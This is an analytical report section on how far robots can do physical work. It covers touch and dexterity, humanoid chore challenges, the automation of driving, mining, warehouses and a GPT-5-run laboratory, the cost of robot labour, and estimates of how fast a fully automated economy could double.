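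Brooks then argues that human dexterity depends on touch. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure and others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense force. He cites two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

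She does light the match, however. The experiment shows that touch makes people faster and surer, but that they can manage a fiddly job without feeling in their fingertips. People with split-hook prostheses farm, weld and do construction work with two rigid fingers on a cable. Neither case is a perfect model for a robot, because the woman could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, and hook users can sense some of the grip through the cable. Both also had a human brain to work out another approach when one failed. The examples show that a crude hand can be very useful under intelligent control, but they don't show that cameras can replace every kind of feeling.

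Brooks also says that neural networks succeeded with speech, images and text only after engineers had found good ways to capture and prepare each signal. Speech systems, for instance, typically cut sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and separate it into frequency bands. Engineers had already learned how to store and transmit sound and pictures so that people elsewhere could make sense of them, but nobody has an equivalent technology for touch. Figure and Tesla were nevertheless training humanoids on video of people at work, which leaves out what those people felt by touch.

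Three examples can't show that every future success will need the same preparation. Video can also carry more information about force than Brooks allows. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson explains how a camera on the robot's wrist can substitute for touch. It shows the rubber fingers bending and the object deforming, so the policy can learn to estimate how hard the robot is pressing. When a robot spreads peanut butter, the camera can show the knife pressing into the bread.

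Some developers are also adding touch. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres away. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements and records what its touch sensors detect. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reports that Figure, one of the two companies Brooks criticised, uses touch sensors and palm cameras in its newer Helix 02 system, so it no longer relies on ordinary vision alone.

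Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. A policy usually reacts to what the sensors detect now, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. This criticism is weaker now that coding agents write robot programs. A program that grasps, checks for a slip and tries another grip is close to the kind of plan he means, though it still needs a sensor that can detect the slip.

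### Fifteen chores

Holson's Humanoid Olympic Games were an unusually clear test of these arguments. In September 2025, he filmed himself doing 15 chores and offered medals to the first robots that could do them too. The chores covered five events (doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet jobs), each with a bronze, silver and gold task. A robot had to work autonomously, in an uncut video at normal speed, but could take up to ten times as long as Holson did. Holson works with Brooks, who cited the challenge as evidence of how much dexterity humanoids lacked.

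Holson chose many of the tasks because he thought the methods of the time would fail at them. Spreading peanut butter seemed to need force feedback, and turning a sock inside out seemed to need a hand with many fingers. He expected the hardest tasks to take a year or a year and a half, and he thought hanging up a dress shirt was three to ten years away.

Robots completed most of the tasks on the list within about three months. IHMC Robotics won the first medal in October, when its robot went through a door with a round knob in 18 seconds. Sunday Robotics' entry rolled matched socks. By December, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15 tasks, including ones involving a key, a greasy pan, a sandwich and a dog-waste bag. These were the chores from its comparison with the vision-language model that had no robot pre-training. The company's robots had simple two-fingered grippers and no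 force sensors. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do.

That is strong evidence that robots can learn delicate tasks from vision, but much weaker evidence that they are ready to do them commercially. A medal requires only one success, and Physical Intelligence's policies failed nearly half the time. Holson warns that a different table, lamp or sock might make them fail, and that each step towards working in more situations seems to take about ten times as much data. After a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026, Brooks similarly told Scientific American that people who see a robot do one thing well tend to assume it has a person's general competence.

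When Holson published a harder list in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* (2026), four medals or parts of medals from the first list were still open:

- going through a self-closing door that opens away from the robot;
- hanging up the dress shirt, with one sleeve inside out at the start;
- peeling an orange without a tool;
- using a key with only one hand after someone drops the keys into it.

The door task has probably just not been claimed yet, since Physical Intelligence had already managed the harder version, in which the door opens towards the robot. The shirt and the orange depended more on hardware. The gripper on Physical Intelligence's robot was too wide for the shirt's sleeve, and the robot could peel the orange only with a metal tool. In April 2026, GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Xingdong Era had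 peeled an orange with robot hands alone. The report is a short news item with no success rate, so it is only weak evidence that a better hand was the missing part.

The new tasks require more speed and strength, and include catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail, throwing a yo-yo and putting a cover on a duvet. An egg tossed from a metre away is in the air for roughly half a second, about as long as π0 waits between sets of images. A robot that plans its movements in such long chunks could miss the egg even with perfect vision. Other tasks require finer finger control, such as opening a granola bar or sorting a hand of cards without showing them. Because readers suspected that some robots only pretended to clean, Holson also added a task in which the robot must wipe up spilled ketchup without leaving any residue.

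The first results made him much more optimistic. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. He still thinks it is an open question whether cameras are enough.

### Cables and hidden connectors

The replies to Brooks are weakest for flexible cables. A car's wiring harness can contain many branches, and each wire bends differently every time someone picks it up. Machines can already cut, strip and crimp the wires, but people still do most of the laying out and threading. More data may help, since in *GigaBrain-0.7* extra robot data improved results most on the task with a soft object. But that task was folding a towel, which can be a centimetre out of line and still be folded. Fitting a cable into its connector may allow less than a millimetre of error, and the robot has to be that precise with a wire that bends unpredictably.

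Manufacturers can remove some of this work by redesigning the product, for example by replacing loose wires with rigid circuit boards or laying cables along channels that a machine can reach. This is harder for a car model that has to fit hundreds of wiring variants into tight spaces, and harder still for equipment already in use.

The other serious difficulty is work done out of sight. Mechanics reach behind an engine to find a bolt by feel, and electricians push plugs into sockets at the back of a cabinet. A wrist camera may be too close to focus there, or the robot's own hand may block its view. People with numb fingers compensate by watching their hands, so their success isn't evidence that poor touch is good enough for jobs where the hands are hidden.

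Teleoperation can't easily supply the missing examples either. An operator who has to rely on a camera and can't feel what the robot touches will also struggle with a hidden bolt, and will record few successful attempts. A person could demonstrate all of Physical Intelligence's chores through the robot's cameras. For hidden work, engineers will probably need better touch sensors, small cameras that fit into the gap, or recordings from devices like the MIT glove.

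Engineers designing a new factory can avoid many jobs that rely on touch by putting bolts and connectors where a robot can see them. But a robot that repairs a 30-year-old pump has to reach them wherever the pump's designers put them.

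## Which physical work would be automated first, and at what cost?

Companies have already automated some driving on known routes, much of the carrying inside warehouses and many routine laboratory steps. Repairs to old equipment will probably need people the longest. Ranking these jobs by the cost of automating them gives much the same order, because supervision, installation and failures can easily cost more than the robot itself, and those costs are lowest where the work is repetitive and one person can supervise dozens of machines.

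### The tasks in a machine-building economy

An economy devoted to building machines would hardly need waiters, doctors or babysitters, though debates about automation often turn to them. The fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates what work such an economy would need. The series of posts, by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, is about how quickly a fully automated economy could grow.

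He starts with US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He assumes that production methods stay as they are today but robots and computer chips replace every worker, then calculates which industries would make up the resulting economy. Construction, machinery, electrical equipment and computers would dominate, while consumer goods and most services would almost disappear.

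Binder then looks at the occupations in those industries. A US government database called O*NET divides each occupation into detailed activities, such as inspecting a part or filling in a record. He weights each activity by the number of people who do it and sorts them by what would have to replace the person.

| Type of task | Share of the total | Possible replacement |
|---|---:|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible to do remotely | about 53% | Nothing, or software |
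| Operating machines such as cars and cranes | 6% | Sensors and an AI controller |
| Reading instruments, measuring and inspecting | 8% | Fixed sensors, or a drone that carries them |
| Hands-on work in factories | about 16% | Robot arms and mobile robots |
| Hands-on work outdoors | about 11% | Rugged machines with interchangeable tools |
| Hands-on installation, maintenance and repair | about 6% | General-purpose robots, perhaps humanoid |

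The last three rows divide the 33% of tasks that need movement and dexterity. Binder expects factory work to be the easiest of them, because engineers can design a factory to remove most of the variation. Construction sites are messier, but excavators and cranes already do much of the heavy work there. Maintenance is hardest because every breakdown is different and the fault is often in a cramped space. If capable AI arrived today, he guesses that the available machines still couldn't do a few percent of all tasks, mainly those that involve handling floppy materials or working by feel.

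The analysis assumes human-level AI, which Binder defines as a system that can do essentially all the work people now do remotely. He argues that such a system could also learn to run machines, because remote work already includes real-time control and spatial reasoning, as when people drive cranes or perform surgery from a distance. But a task is labelled "remote" if a person could do it through a screen, so the 53% is not an estimate of what today's AI can automate. Current agents still fail most long office tasks, and GPT-6 Astra often understood a robot task that it couldn't physically complete.

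Binder's weights could also be misleading because they are based on the number of workers, not the hours spent on each activity. Suppose a welder's job has ten listed activities, five of which are paperwork and inspection tasks that take a total of one hour a day. Hands-on work would then be half of the listed activities but take up seven hours of an eight-hour day. If many industrial jobs are like this, the true share of hands-on labour is well above 33%.

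Adding up shares also overlooks Amdahl's law, under which the tasks that aren't sped up limit the total gain. If AI did everything except the hands-on third, and the shares did match working hours, each worker could produce at most about three times as much as before. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call such slowly improving tasks "weak links" and argue that they restrain growth from automation. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder accepts the limit but thinks it leaves a lot of room, because if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. They disagree mainly about how many tasks will remain hard to automate, and for how long. A count of task types can't settle that, so the record of machines already at work is more useful evidence.

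### Robotaxis

Driving belongs to Binder's 6%, and it shows how long automation can take even when a machine needs no hands. Google's engineers had been working on self-driving cars for six years when a blind man rode alone through Austin in one of their test cars in October 2015. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By September 2026 it operated in 13 metropolitan areas, according to Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026).

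Nearly eleven years passed between the first ride of this kind and service in 13 areas. Binder attributes some of Waymo's slow expansion to having to map each new city and adapt the software to it, which a system with human-level intelligence would not have to do.

The precedent of self-driving cars could be too pessimistic for a robot in a fenced-off factory cell, where a mistake might damage a part but is unlikely to kill anyone. It could be too optimistic for repair work, which requires handling objects, because a car only has to control its steering, speed and brakes and avoid hitting anything.

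*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California in September 2026, up 50% from a year earlier. Growth has been uneven. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months that year, and September's rides were only about 8% above April's peak. Between July and September, cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger, so each mile with a passenger had to cover the cost of driving nearly two miles.

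People still help the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one assistant for every 43 vehicles. This doesn't count the staff who clean, charge or repair the cars.

It was unclear at first how often these assistants step in. When US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, none disclosed a figure, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The companies also tolerated different network delays, which matters if a car needs advice quickly. Markey's office argues that remote assistance needs much stricter safeguards when the car has no backup driver.

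In data since published by California's regulator, Hubbard counts 161,824 remote-assistance stops from July to September, or about four per 100 rides. Cars stopped for help once every 200 miles or so, with or without a passenger. At the weekly mileage Waymo reported in February, each car would need help about once a day. One person could therefore serve many cars, but the service would still need someone watching.

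### Mines, ports and warehouses

Driving in a mine is easier than driving in a city because the operator owns the roads, decides who may use them and sends trucks along the same routes all day. Automation also saves more labour per vehicle, since a truck that runs day and night for a year needs more than four full-time drivers working 2,000 hours each.

Even so, the technology spread slowly at first. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu launched its first commercial driverless haulage system in 2008 and commissioned its 1,000th very large driverless truck in 2026, according to *Komatsu becomes first OEM to commission 1,000 ultra-class autonomous haul trucks*. The 1,000th truck carries 290 tonnes at a gold mine in Nevada.

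Growth has recently been much faster, mainly in China. The number of driverless haul trucks worldwide rose from 2,080 in July 2024 to 3,832 a year later, according to figures from the data company GlobalData reported by Mining Technology. China's fleet grew from 562 to 2,090, which accounted for 87% of the increase. Australia had 1,024. One Chinese coal mine, Baishihu, had 420.

The same report expects close to 5,000 trucks by the end of 2030. That looks too low, because it would mean adding fewer than 1,200 in five and a half years, after a single year that added 1,752. The Chinese supplier CiDi says it alone has shipped more than 1,900 (Gonzalez, 2026, *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*), although some of those may not be working yet.

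At the end of 2025, seventeen years after the first commercial driverless system, people still drove nearly all mine trucks. The world's surface mines had 240,313 large machines, of which 62% were trucks, according to *Surface Mining Equipment Industry Report 2025* (2026). That makes about 149,000 trucks, of which roughly 3% were driverless. The counts of all trucks and of driverless trucks may define trucks differently, but driverless trucks would be a minority after any plausible correction.

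Mines with self-driving trucks need people for other jobs. *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* (Evans, 2026) describes operators redefining roles and retraining workers. Similar machines are appearing elsewhere. Binder lists excavators and pile-drivers on construction sites, and cranes that stack containers with nobody in the cab. Daniela Rus, director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, told a panel that robot fleets now move shipping containers day and night without human intervention, according to the World Economic Forum's *'The hardest advances in robotics are behind us'*.

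Warehouses have gone furthest in the number of robots they use. Amazon has more than a million mobile robots. Its older ones had to stay behind fences, but newer ones move freely among workers. But carrying a shelf across a flat floor is much easier than taking an unfamiliar object off it. Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, told the World Economic Forum that manipulation is "almost a holy grail" in the field. To pick up a cup of water, a robot has to judge how heavy it is, how firmly to grip it and whether it is slipping.

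None of these machines has a humanlike body, and most have no hands. That supports Binder's view that a machine-building economy could automate a lot of work without humanoids. But the work he categorizes as easy to automate isn't necessarily quick to automate, since the trucks and taxis took more than a decade to reach their present scale. He would answer that this happened without human-level AI.

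### A laboratory run by GPT-5

Laboratory work combines several of Binder's categories, because designing an experiment is remote work, measuring the result is perception, and moving liquids takes fine control. Specialized machines already do much of the liquid handling, so a laboratory is a good place to test what a language model adds. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

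The aim was to make a fluorescent green protein as cheaply as possible without using living cells. The process mixes DNA that encodes the protein with lysate, the working contents of broken-open bacteria, and then adds sugars, salts, amino acids and other ingredients. Small changes in the recipe can have large and unexpected effects. The laboratory repeated a cycle:

1. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 tiny wells, each plate with 78 recipes in four copies, plus controls.
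2. Software checked that the ingredients were available and that the robots could dispense the amounts.
3. Robots mixed the ingredients, kept the plates warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured how brightly each well glowed.
4. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next plates.

In six rounds over six months, the system tested about 36,000 recipes. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Only two of the 480 plates GPT-5 designed had basic flaws. In one of them, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in the wells.

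GPT-5 also suggested several of the cheap ingredients that had made the previous record possible, before anyone gave it the paper describing that record.

It is harder to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5. The largest improvement followed the third round, when staff changed the DNA, prepared the lysate better and gave the model a web browser, data-analysis tools and the earlier paper, any of which could have helped. DNA and lysate made up more than 90% of the cost of the previous record recipe, and Ginkgo's procedure used smaller fixed doses of both in every well. Judging from the published costs, the smaller doses account for about five-sixths of the fall in cost per litre. Less lysate might well have reduced the yield, so GPT-5's recipe still had to make up for any loss.

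The $422 record also depended on a step that people did by hand. It comes from small tubes, which let in more oxygen than the robots' 384-well plates do. In those plates, the same recipe made only about a tenth as much protein per litre.

People also wrote the robots' procedures, loaded the ingredients, and reformulated some ingredients after GPT-5 noticed that identical wells gave different results. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work needed human oversight and covered only one protein and one production system. Smith and colleagues tried one of the top recipes on twelve other proteins and detected nine of them.

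The experiment is good evidence that a language model can run a long series of physical experiments when the equipment is already automated and every result is a number. It provides little evidence about less standardised laboratory work, where somebody has to set up new equipment or notice that a sample looks wrong.

### What an hour of robot work costs

A robot that works slowly has to run for longer to replace an hour of human work. A fair comparison with wages therefore divides the robot's hourly cost by its output:

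cost per human-equivalent hour = (price / lifetime hours + upkeep + energy + computing + supervision) / relative output

Relative output is the amount of acceptable work a robot does in an hour, as a share of what a person does. Suppose a robot costs $20,000 and lasts 12,000 hours, or six years of single shifts. The purchase price comes to $1.67 per hour of use. If the robot does 30% as much as a person, the purchase price comes to $5.56 for the amount of work a person does in an hour, before any other costs.

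Robots also have running costs. As an illustration, upkeep and computing might cost $1 an hour each. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that a robot uses about one kilowatt, which costs 15 cents an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a supervisor earns $30 an hour and watches ten robots, that adds $3 an hour to the cost of each robot.

Fitting the robot into a workplace, called integration, includes building fixtures, connecting other equipment, programming and testing. Binder says that integrating an industrial arm typically costs several times as much as the arm. If integration costs three times as much as this robot, it adds $60,000, or $5 an hour.

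| Costs included | Per robot-hour | Per human-equivalent hour, at 30% output |
|---|---:|---:|
| Purchase only | $1.67 | $5.56 |
| Also upkeep, energy and computing | $3.82 | $12.72 |
| Also one supervisor for ten robots | $6.82 | $22.72 |
| Also $60,000 for integration | $11.82 | $39.39 |
| The same, with one supervisor per robot | $38.82 | $129.39 |

Counting every expense except constant supervision, the robot costs about $39 to do the work that a $30-an-hour employee does in an hour. If the robot itself were free, the cost would fall only to about $34. If its output rose from 30% to 40% of a person's, the cost would fall to just under $30. Better control software can therefore reduce the cost of a slow robot's work more than cheaper hardware can.

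Supervision makes an even larger difference. At Waymo's ratio of one assistant to 43 vehicles, a $30-an-hour assistant would cost 70 cents per vehicle-hour. A robot that needs someone beside it all day can't compete with that person at any price unless it works faster than they do. The World Economic Forum panellists expected remote human control to remain essential because robots still improvise badly when a process breaks down. If robots often need help and each remote operator can help only one at a time, the saving from sharing operators quickly disappears.

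Computing could also cost far more than a dollar an hour. Astra cost roughly $2 per successful pick-and-place task when used as a direct policy. At that rate, the model alone would cost about $20 an hour for a robot that completed ten tasks an hour. Running a small specialised policy on the robot's own computer avoids most of that cost.

### The cost of failures

The table leaves out the cost of failures. Suppose the same robot does 20 jobs an hour, one in 50 goes wrong, and each failure costs $10 in damaged goods and human time. Failures then cost $4 per robot-hour, more than twice the robot's purchase price spread over its working hours, and add about $13 to the cost of a human-equivalent hour. A 90% success rate would be excellent on many robot benchmarks, but at that rate failures would add about $67 per human-equivalent hour, which could make this robot commercially useless.

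The cost of each failure matters as much as the failure rate. A warehouse robot that drops a T-shirt can usually pick it up again, but a repair robot that breaks a connector may stop a whole production line while someone orders the part. Factories can reduce failures by making parts easier to grip or adding a sensor that catches a bad part before the next step, and spread the expense over millions of identical items. A maintenance robot rarely does the same job often enough to justify such changes.

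### Published estimates

The most optimistic published figures leave out much of this. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, if it replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock. He assumes full human output, which may be reasonable for the future robot with human-level AI that he describes. At 30% output and one shift a day, the same robot would take about 20 months to pay for itself, even with no running costs. Binder's series also considers a robot that costs ten times as much, which would need about 14 months of continuous work at full output.

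At the other extreme, a slow robot may never pay for itself. In the example with integration and one supervisor for ten robots, the robot does $9 worth of work an hour if a human's wage is $30, and it costs $5.15 an hour to run. Over its lifetime it earns $46,200 after running costs, which is less than the $80,000 spent on the robot and its installation.

Live in the Future's *A Humanoid Robot Costs $5.11* (2026) compares its estimate of $5.11 an hour with $48.27, the average hourly cost of employing a US private-sector worker, including benefits. The article concludes that capability, not economics, has always held robots back. But the two are hard to separate, since a less capable robot produces less and needs more help. If a robot had 30% of a person's output, a cost of $5.11 per human-equivalent hour would allow only $1.53 for each hour it ran, which wouldn't even pay for the $20,000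 robot. The robot that costs $39 an hour would still save money compared with the $48.27 average, though that average includes many well-paid office jobs.

Robot prices vary widely, and the price of a cheap robot that can walk and wave is a poor guide to the price of one that can do a job. Binder gives about $13,500 for Unitree's child-sized G1 and reports that Tesla is aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the current cost of humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, because companies build them in small numbers with a lot of custom engineering. At $200,000, with the same 12,000-hour life and 30% output, the purchase price alone is about $56 per human-equivalent hour. Rus told the World Economic Forum panel that a robot able to wash dishes or fold clothes might cost half a million dollars, or about $139 per human-equivalent hour on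 the same assumptions.

Smith and colleagues say that ingredients and disposable supplies cost more than staff in an automated laboratory. Replacing the remaining workers would save relatively little, and the main benefit is running more experiments.

In factories, AI may reduce integration costs first. Binder expects capable AI to work out most of the process, so engineers would no longer have to plan every movement in advance. Coding agents can already do part of this, as Claude's programming in Project Fetch showed. In the example above, an agent that halved the integration bill would save $2.50 per robot-hour, which is more than the robot's purchase price adds per hour.

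## How fast could machines build more machines?

The most detailed estimates suggest that a fully automated economy could double its output every one to two years with today's production methods, but the first doubling would take about four years starting from today's economy. These estimates assume that AI and robots can already do all the necessary work, so they don't indicate when full automation might happen. Davidson and Hadshar, in their 2025 note for Forethought, call such growth an industrial explosion and expect it to speed up.

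### The doubling time

The number of machines grows when machines make new ones faster than old ones wear out. If both rates stay constant,

doubling time = ln 2 / (new equipment per year − wear per year)

The doubling time for a stock of equipment is ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by its net growth rate, which is the share of the existing stock built each year minus the share that wears out. If 100 units of equipment, including robots, machine tools and power stations, make 60 new units a year while 10 wear out, the net rate is 0.5 and the stock doubles in about 1.4 years. At that rate, it would be nearly 150 times as large after ten years. If the same equipment made only 20 units a year, doubling would take 6.9 years.

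The formula assumes that new equipment starts work immediately. If each unit takes a year to install, the doubling time in the example rises from 1.4 to 2.1 years. The delay also reduces the benefit of faster production. Producing equipment five times as fast would cut the doubling time to about three months without the delay, but only to about eight months with it.

A shortage of one input can stop growth. Suppose every new unit needs a special chip, and the only chip factory supplies enough for 25 units a year. The machines could still make every other part for 60 units a year, but they can complete only 25. The first doubling now takes about 11 years. The stock then levels off at 250 units, because replacing the 10% that wear out each year uses up all the chips. If the chip supply instead grows by 15% a year, the stock eventually grows at about the same rate and doubles every five years.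 Unless engineers find a substitute, the essential input whose supply grows most slowly sets the long-run growth rate.

### People working under AI direction

Davidson and Hadshar expect the first gains to come from human workers. People in factories and on building sites would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would use the data to advise them in real time and reorganise production. This requires no new robots, so it could start as soon as AI can plan and advise well enough. Forethought thinks this could produce a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold within a few years.

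The estimate multiplies three gains. Individual workers become about twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better organisation triples output, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. The manual workforce doubles as people who lost office jobs to AI move into physical work.

The weakest premise is that these gains multiply. Top firms succeed partly because they have better workers and equipment, so the first two gains overlap. Doubling the workforce also won't double output if the new workers have no machines to use, although some could work night shifts on machines that are now idle.

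Binder expects much less from better management. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026), he reports that US plants at the 90th percentile produce about 50% more from the same inputs than average plants. Only about a third of the spread between good and bad plants comes from management and other factors that AI could improve. If AI made workers 1.5 times as productive, better management added 20% and the workforce grew by half, output would be 2.7 times as high. That would be a very large gain, but far less than tenfold, and it would depend on workers accepting constant monitoring.

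### Robot factories

In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the human workers and make more machines. A network of factories would make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and so on, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Forethought estimates that this network could double in size about once a year with current physical technology, and supports the figure with two rough calculations.

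One estimate compares what US factories produce with the capital they use. In 2022, manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so factories would take about two years to produce as much value as their capital was worth. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could make this two to four times faster.

The other calculation starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. It works day and night at twice the average pace, so it replaces six workers who earn $40,000 each and pays for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would mean building factories in weeks instead of a year or two, and recovering the cost of each factory in months instead of the usual many years. These problems raise the estimated doubling time to one or two years. Davidson and Hadshar then lower it to about a year, because AI would do the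 design and management work that now makes up part of a robot's cost.

Neither calculation accounts for wear. A humanoid that lasts 12,000 working hours, as in the earlier cost example, would wear out after about 16 months of continuous use. The first calculation also leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that factories depend on. Davidson and Hadshar put the initial doubling time at around a year in their main text, but end their appendix with "a few years". For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, while popular products such as smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years.

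The most doubtful premise is that robots can do everything. Repairs, such as fixing a broken pump in a robot factory, are among the hardest jobs to automate. If only people can do them, the number of repairers eventually limits the number of factories.

### Nanotechnology

The last stage would use microscopic machines that can build a wide range of structures. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the stock of machines could then double in days or weeks. They reason that small things copy themselves faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit-fly populations in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Flies and rats are a better comparison than bacteria because they have brains, and a machine that builds an economy would have to follow complicated instructions.

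They also estimate how far production could expand. If robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and each needed 100 watts, about as much as a human body uses, there could be 100 trillion of them. That is more than 12,000 for every living person and about a billion times the number of humanoids built by 2025. If robots became cheaper with experience at a typical industrial rate, building that many would cut the doubling time from a year to a few hours.

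This stage has the least evidence. The fruit fly proves that something with a brain can reproduce in days, but it can't make industrial equipment such as turbines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026), Binder points out that even the fastest algae, which double every couple of hours, cannot generate electricity or send energy over long distances. The calculation from experience also assumes that a trend will continue through about 30 doublings of production and that no shortage of parts or materials will interrupt it.

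### Is the loop stronger in industry than in software?

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026), Davidson and MacAskill claim that the case for a self-reinforcing loop is stronger for physical industry than for software. The arithmetic in the 2025 note is a good reason to believe this.

Industry can keep growing at a steady rate even if technology doesn't improve, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. Any improvement that makes robots easier to build shortens the time to the next doubling. AI research on a fixed stock of chips, by contrast, slows down unless each doubling of research effort at least doubles software efficiency.

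Davidson and Hadshar collected data on how quickly costs fall with experience in related industries. They conclude that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings (a roughly thousandfold increase) would take the following times.

| Doublings in robot numbers before the growth rate doubles | Time for ten doublings |
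|---|---:|
| Never (technology stands still) | 10 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 2.0 years |

In the US economy as a whole, efficiency doubles once for every three doublings of production. The same modest rate of learning produces acceleration in industry, whereas in the software model it would correspond to an *r* of about one-third, and each doubling would take four times as long as the last.

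But past falls in cost may be a poor guide to what robots would achieve. Much of the saving came from employing fewer people, which no longer helps once labour is nearly free. Growth then depends mainly on how much equipment it takes to make more equipment. Binder calculates in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* that the fastest rate at which the US economy could reproduce itself with free labour has more than halved since 1947, because companies replaced workers with costly machinery. AI might reverse this decline, but the decline makes the acceleration less certain than the steady growth.

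A stronger loop can also be a slower one, since each round of the industrial loop needs new factories.

### Binder's four estimates

Binder's series replaces Forethought's rough calculations with the US input-output tables he also used to count tasks. Making machinery requires steel, making steel requires electricity, and generating electricity requires machinery. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) combines the tables for 398 industries with data on how much equipment each industry uses and how quickly it wears out. It again assumes that robots and computer chips replace all workers. Binder then uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that can grow together fastest if they reinvest everything they make.

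That mix contains far more machinery, metal and construction than today's economy. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026) therefore examines how long the transition would take. Part 3 changes the production methods, and Part 4 explores the fastest possible energy supply.

| Part | What it assumes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Today's methods, in an economy already arranged for growth | Output doubles in 9 to 14 months |
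| 1, with consumption | The same, but people consume part of the output | Output doubles in 1.2 to 2.2 years |
| 2 | Today's methods, starting from today's economy | Energy output doubles in about 4 years, then again in about 2 |
| 3 | The best mix of existing and older methods | Output doubles in 4 to 8 months |
| 4 | Advanced solar power, with energy as the only limit | Output could double in 10 days to a month |

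Part 2 is the most useful for judging what would happen soon after full automation. Machinery and metal production double within months, because they start small and the rest of the economy can supply them. Electricity takes much longer, because it is already a large industry and a power station needs a lot of equipment relative to its output. If the economy invests half its output and new equipment takes half a year to come into use, energy output doubles in 4.3 years. With 30% invested and a one-year delay, it takes 6.7 years. Demolishing shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most.

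These times are probably somewhat optimistic. Binder's model has an imaginary planner who always expands the right industries, whereas real investors might build too many robot factories and too few power stations. On the other hand, an economy that reaches full automation in ten years will probably contain more robots than today's, which would shorten the times.

The faster growth in Part 3 comes partly from removing things that only human workers need, such as offices and driver's cabs, and partly from using older methods. A steel mill from 1947 might employ fifty people where a modern one employs five, but it needs less machinery for each tonne of steel. If robots make labour cheap, the old mill becomes the better design. Fast growth also favours cheap equipment that wears out quickly, since a machine built to last 30 years would spend most of its life as a tiny part of a much larger economy.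 Combining methods from different decades takes a lot of guesswork, so these estimates are less reliable than those in Part 1.

A reader of Forethought's note objected that a factory powered by solar panels can't copy itself faster than the panels collect the energy needed to make them. This is a serious limit today, when panels at a power plant take about a year to collect that much energy. Part 4 puts the doubling time of an economy that runs on such panels at about 1.4 years. Binder sketches a system of very thin panels that need to last only one year. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, it would generate the energy needed to make it in about 10 days. Including the factories that make it and the delays in building them, the system could double in 16 days. Nobody has built such a system, and some of the materials are not yet in large-scale use. Binder suspects that robots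 and chips, which have much longer supply chains, might then become the limit.

Raw materials look less restrictive, because mining accounts for only about 1% of output. Doubling the economy would take about as much new copper as people have ever mined, and it would have to come from poorer ore. In an economy ten times today's size, mining a tonne of copper would take about three times as much equipment. Aluminium, which is much cheaper and more plentiful, could replace copper in most electrical uses. Oil is scarcer, and building an economy four times as large would use up most of the known reserves. Switching to solar or nuclear power would avoid that limit but slow growth, so that at today's costs the economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

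### Robots, chips and power today

Robot production today is tiny compared with what these estimates require. The Chinese company Unitree shipped more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025. Figure and 1X, two American makers, have opened factories that can build about 10,000 robots a year, and the companies hope to reach 100,000 within a few years. Tesla talks of a production line for a million a year, but it failed to deliver the 10,000 humanoids it had promised for 2025. Announced capacity is therefore weak evidence of future output, and even shipments don't show how many robots do useful work.

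Part 2 cites an estimate by Epoch AI that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. Suppose they made 25,000 in total in 2025. To reach five million in 2030, production would have to double about every eight months. Epoch's comparison with more established kinds of robot suggests a doubling every 10 to 16 months, which would bring production in 2030 to between about 340,000 and 1.6 million. Epoch's estimate is possible, but production would have to grow much faster than it has in those industries.

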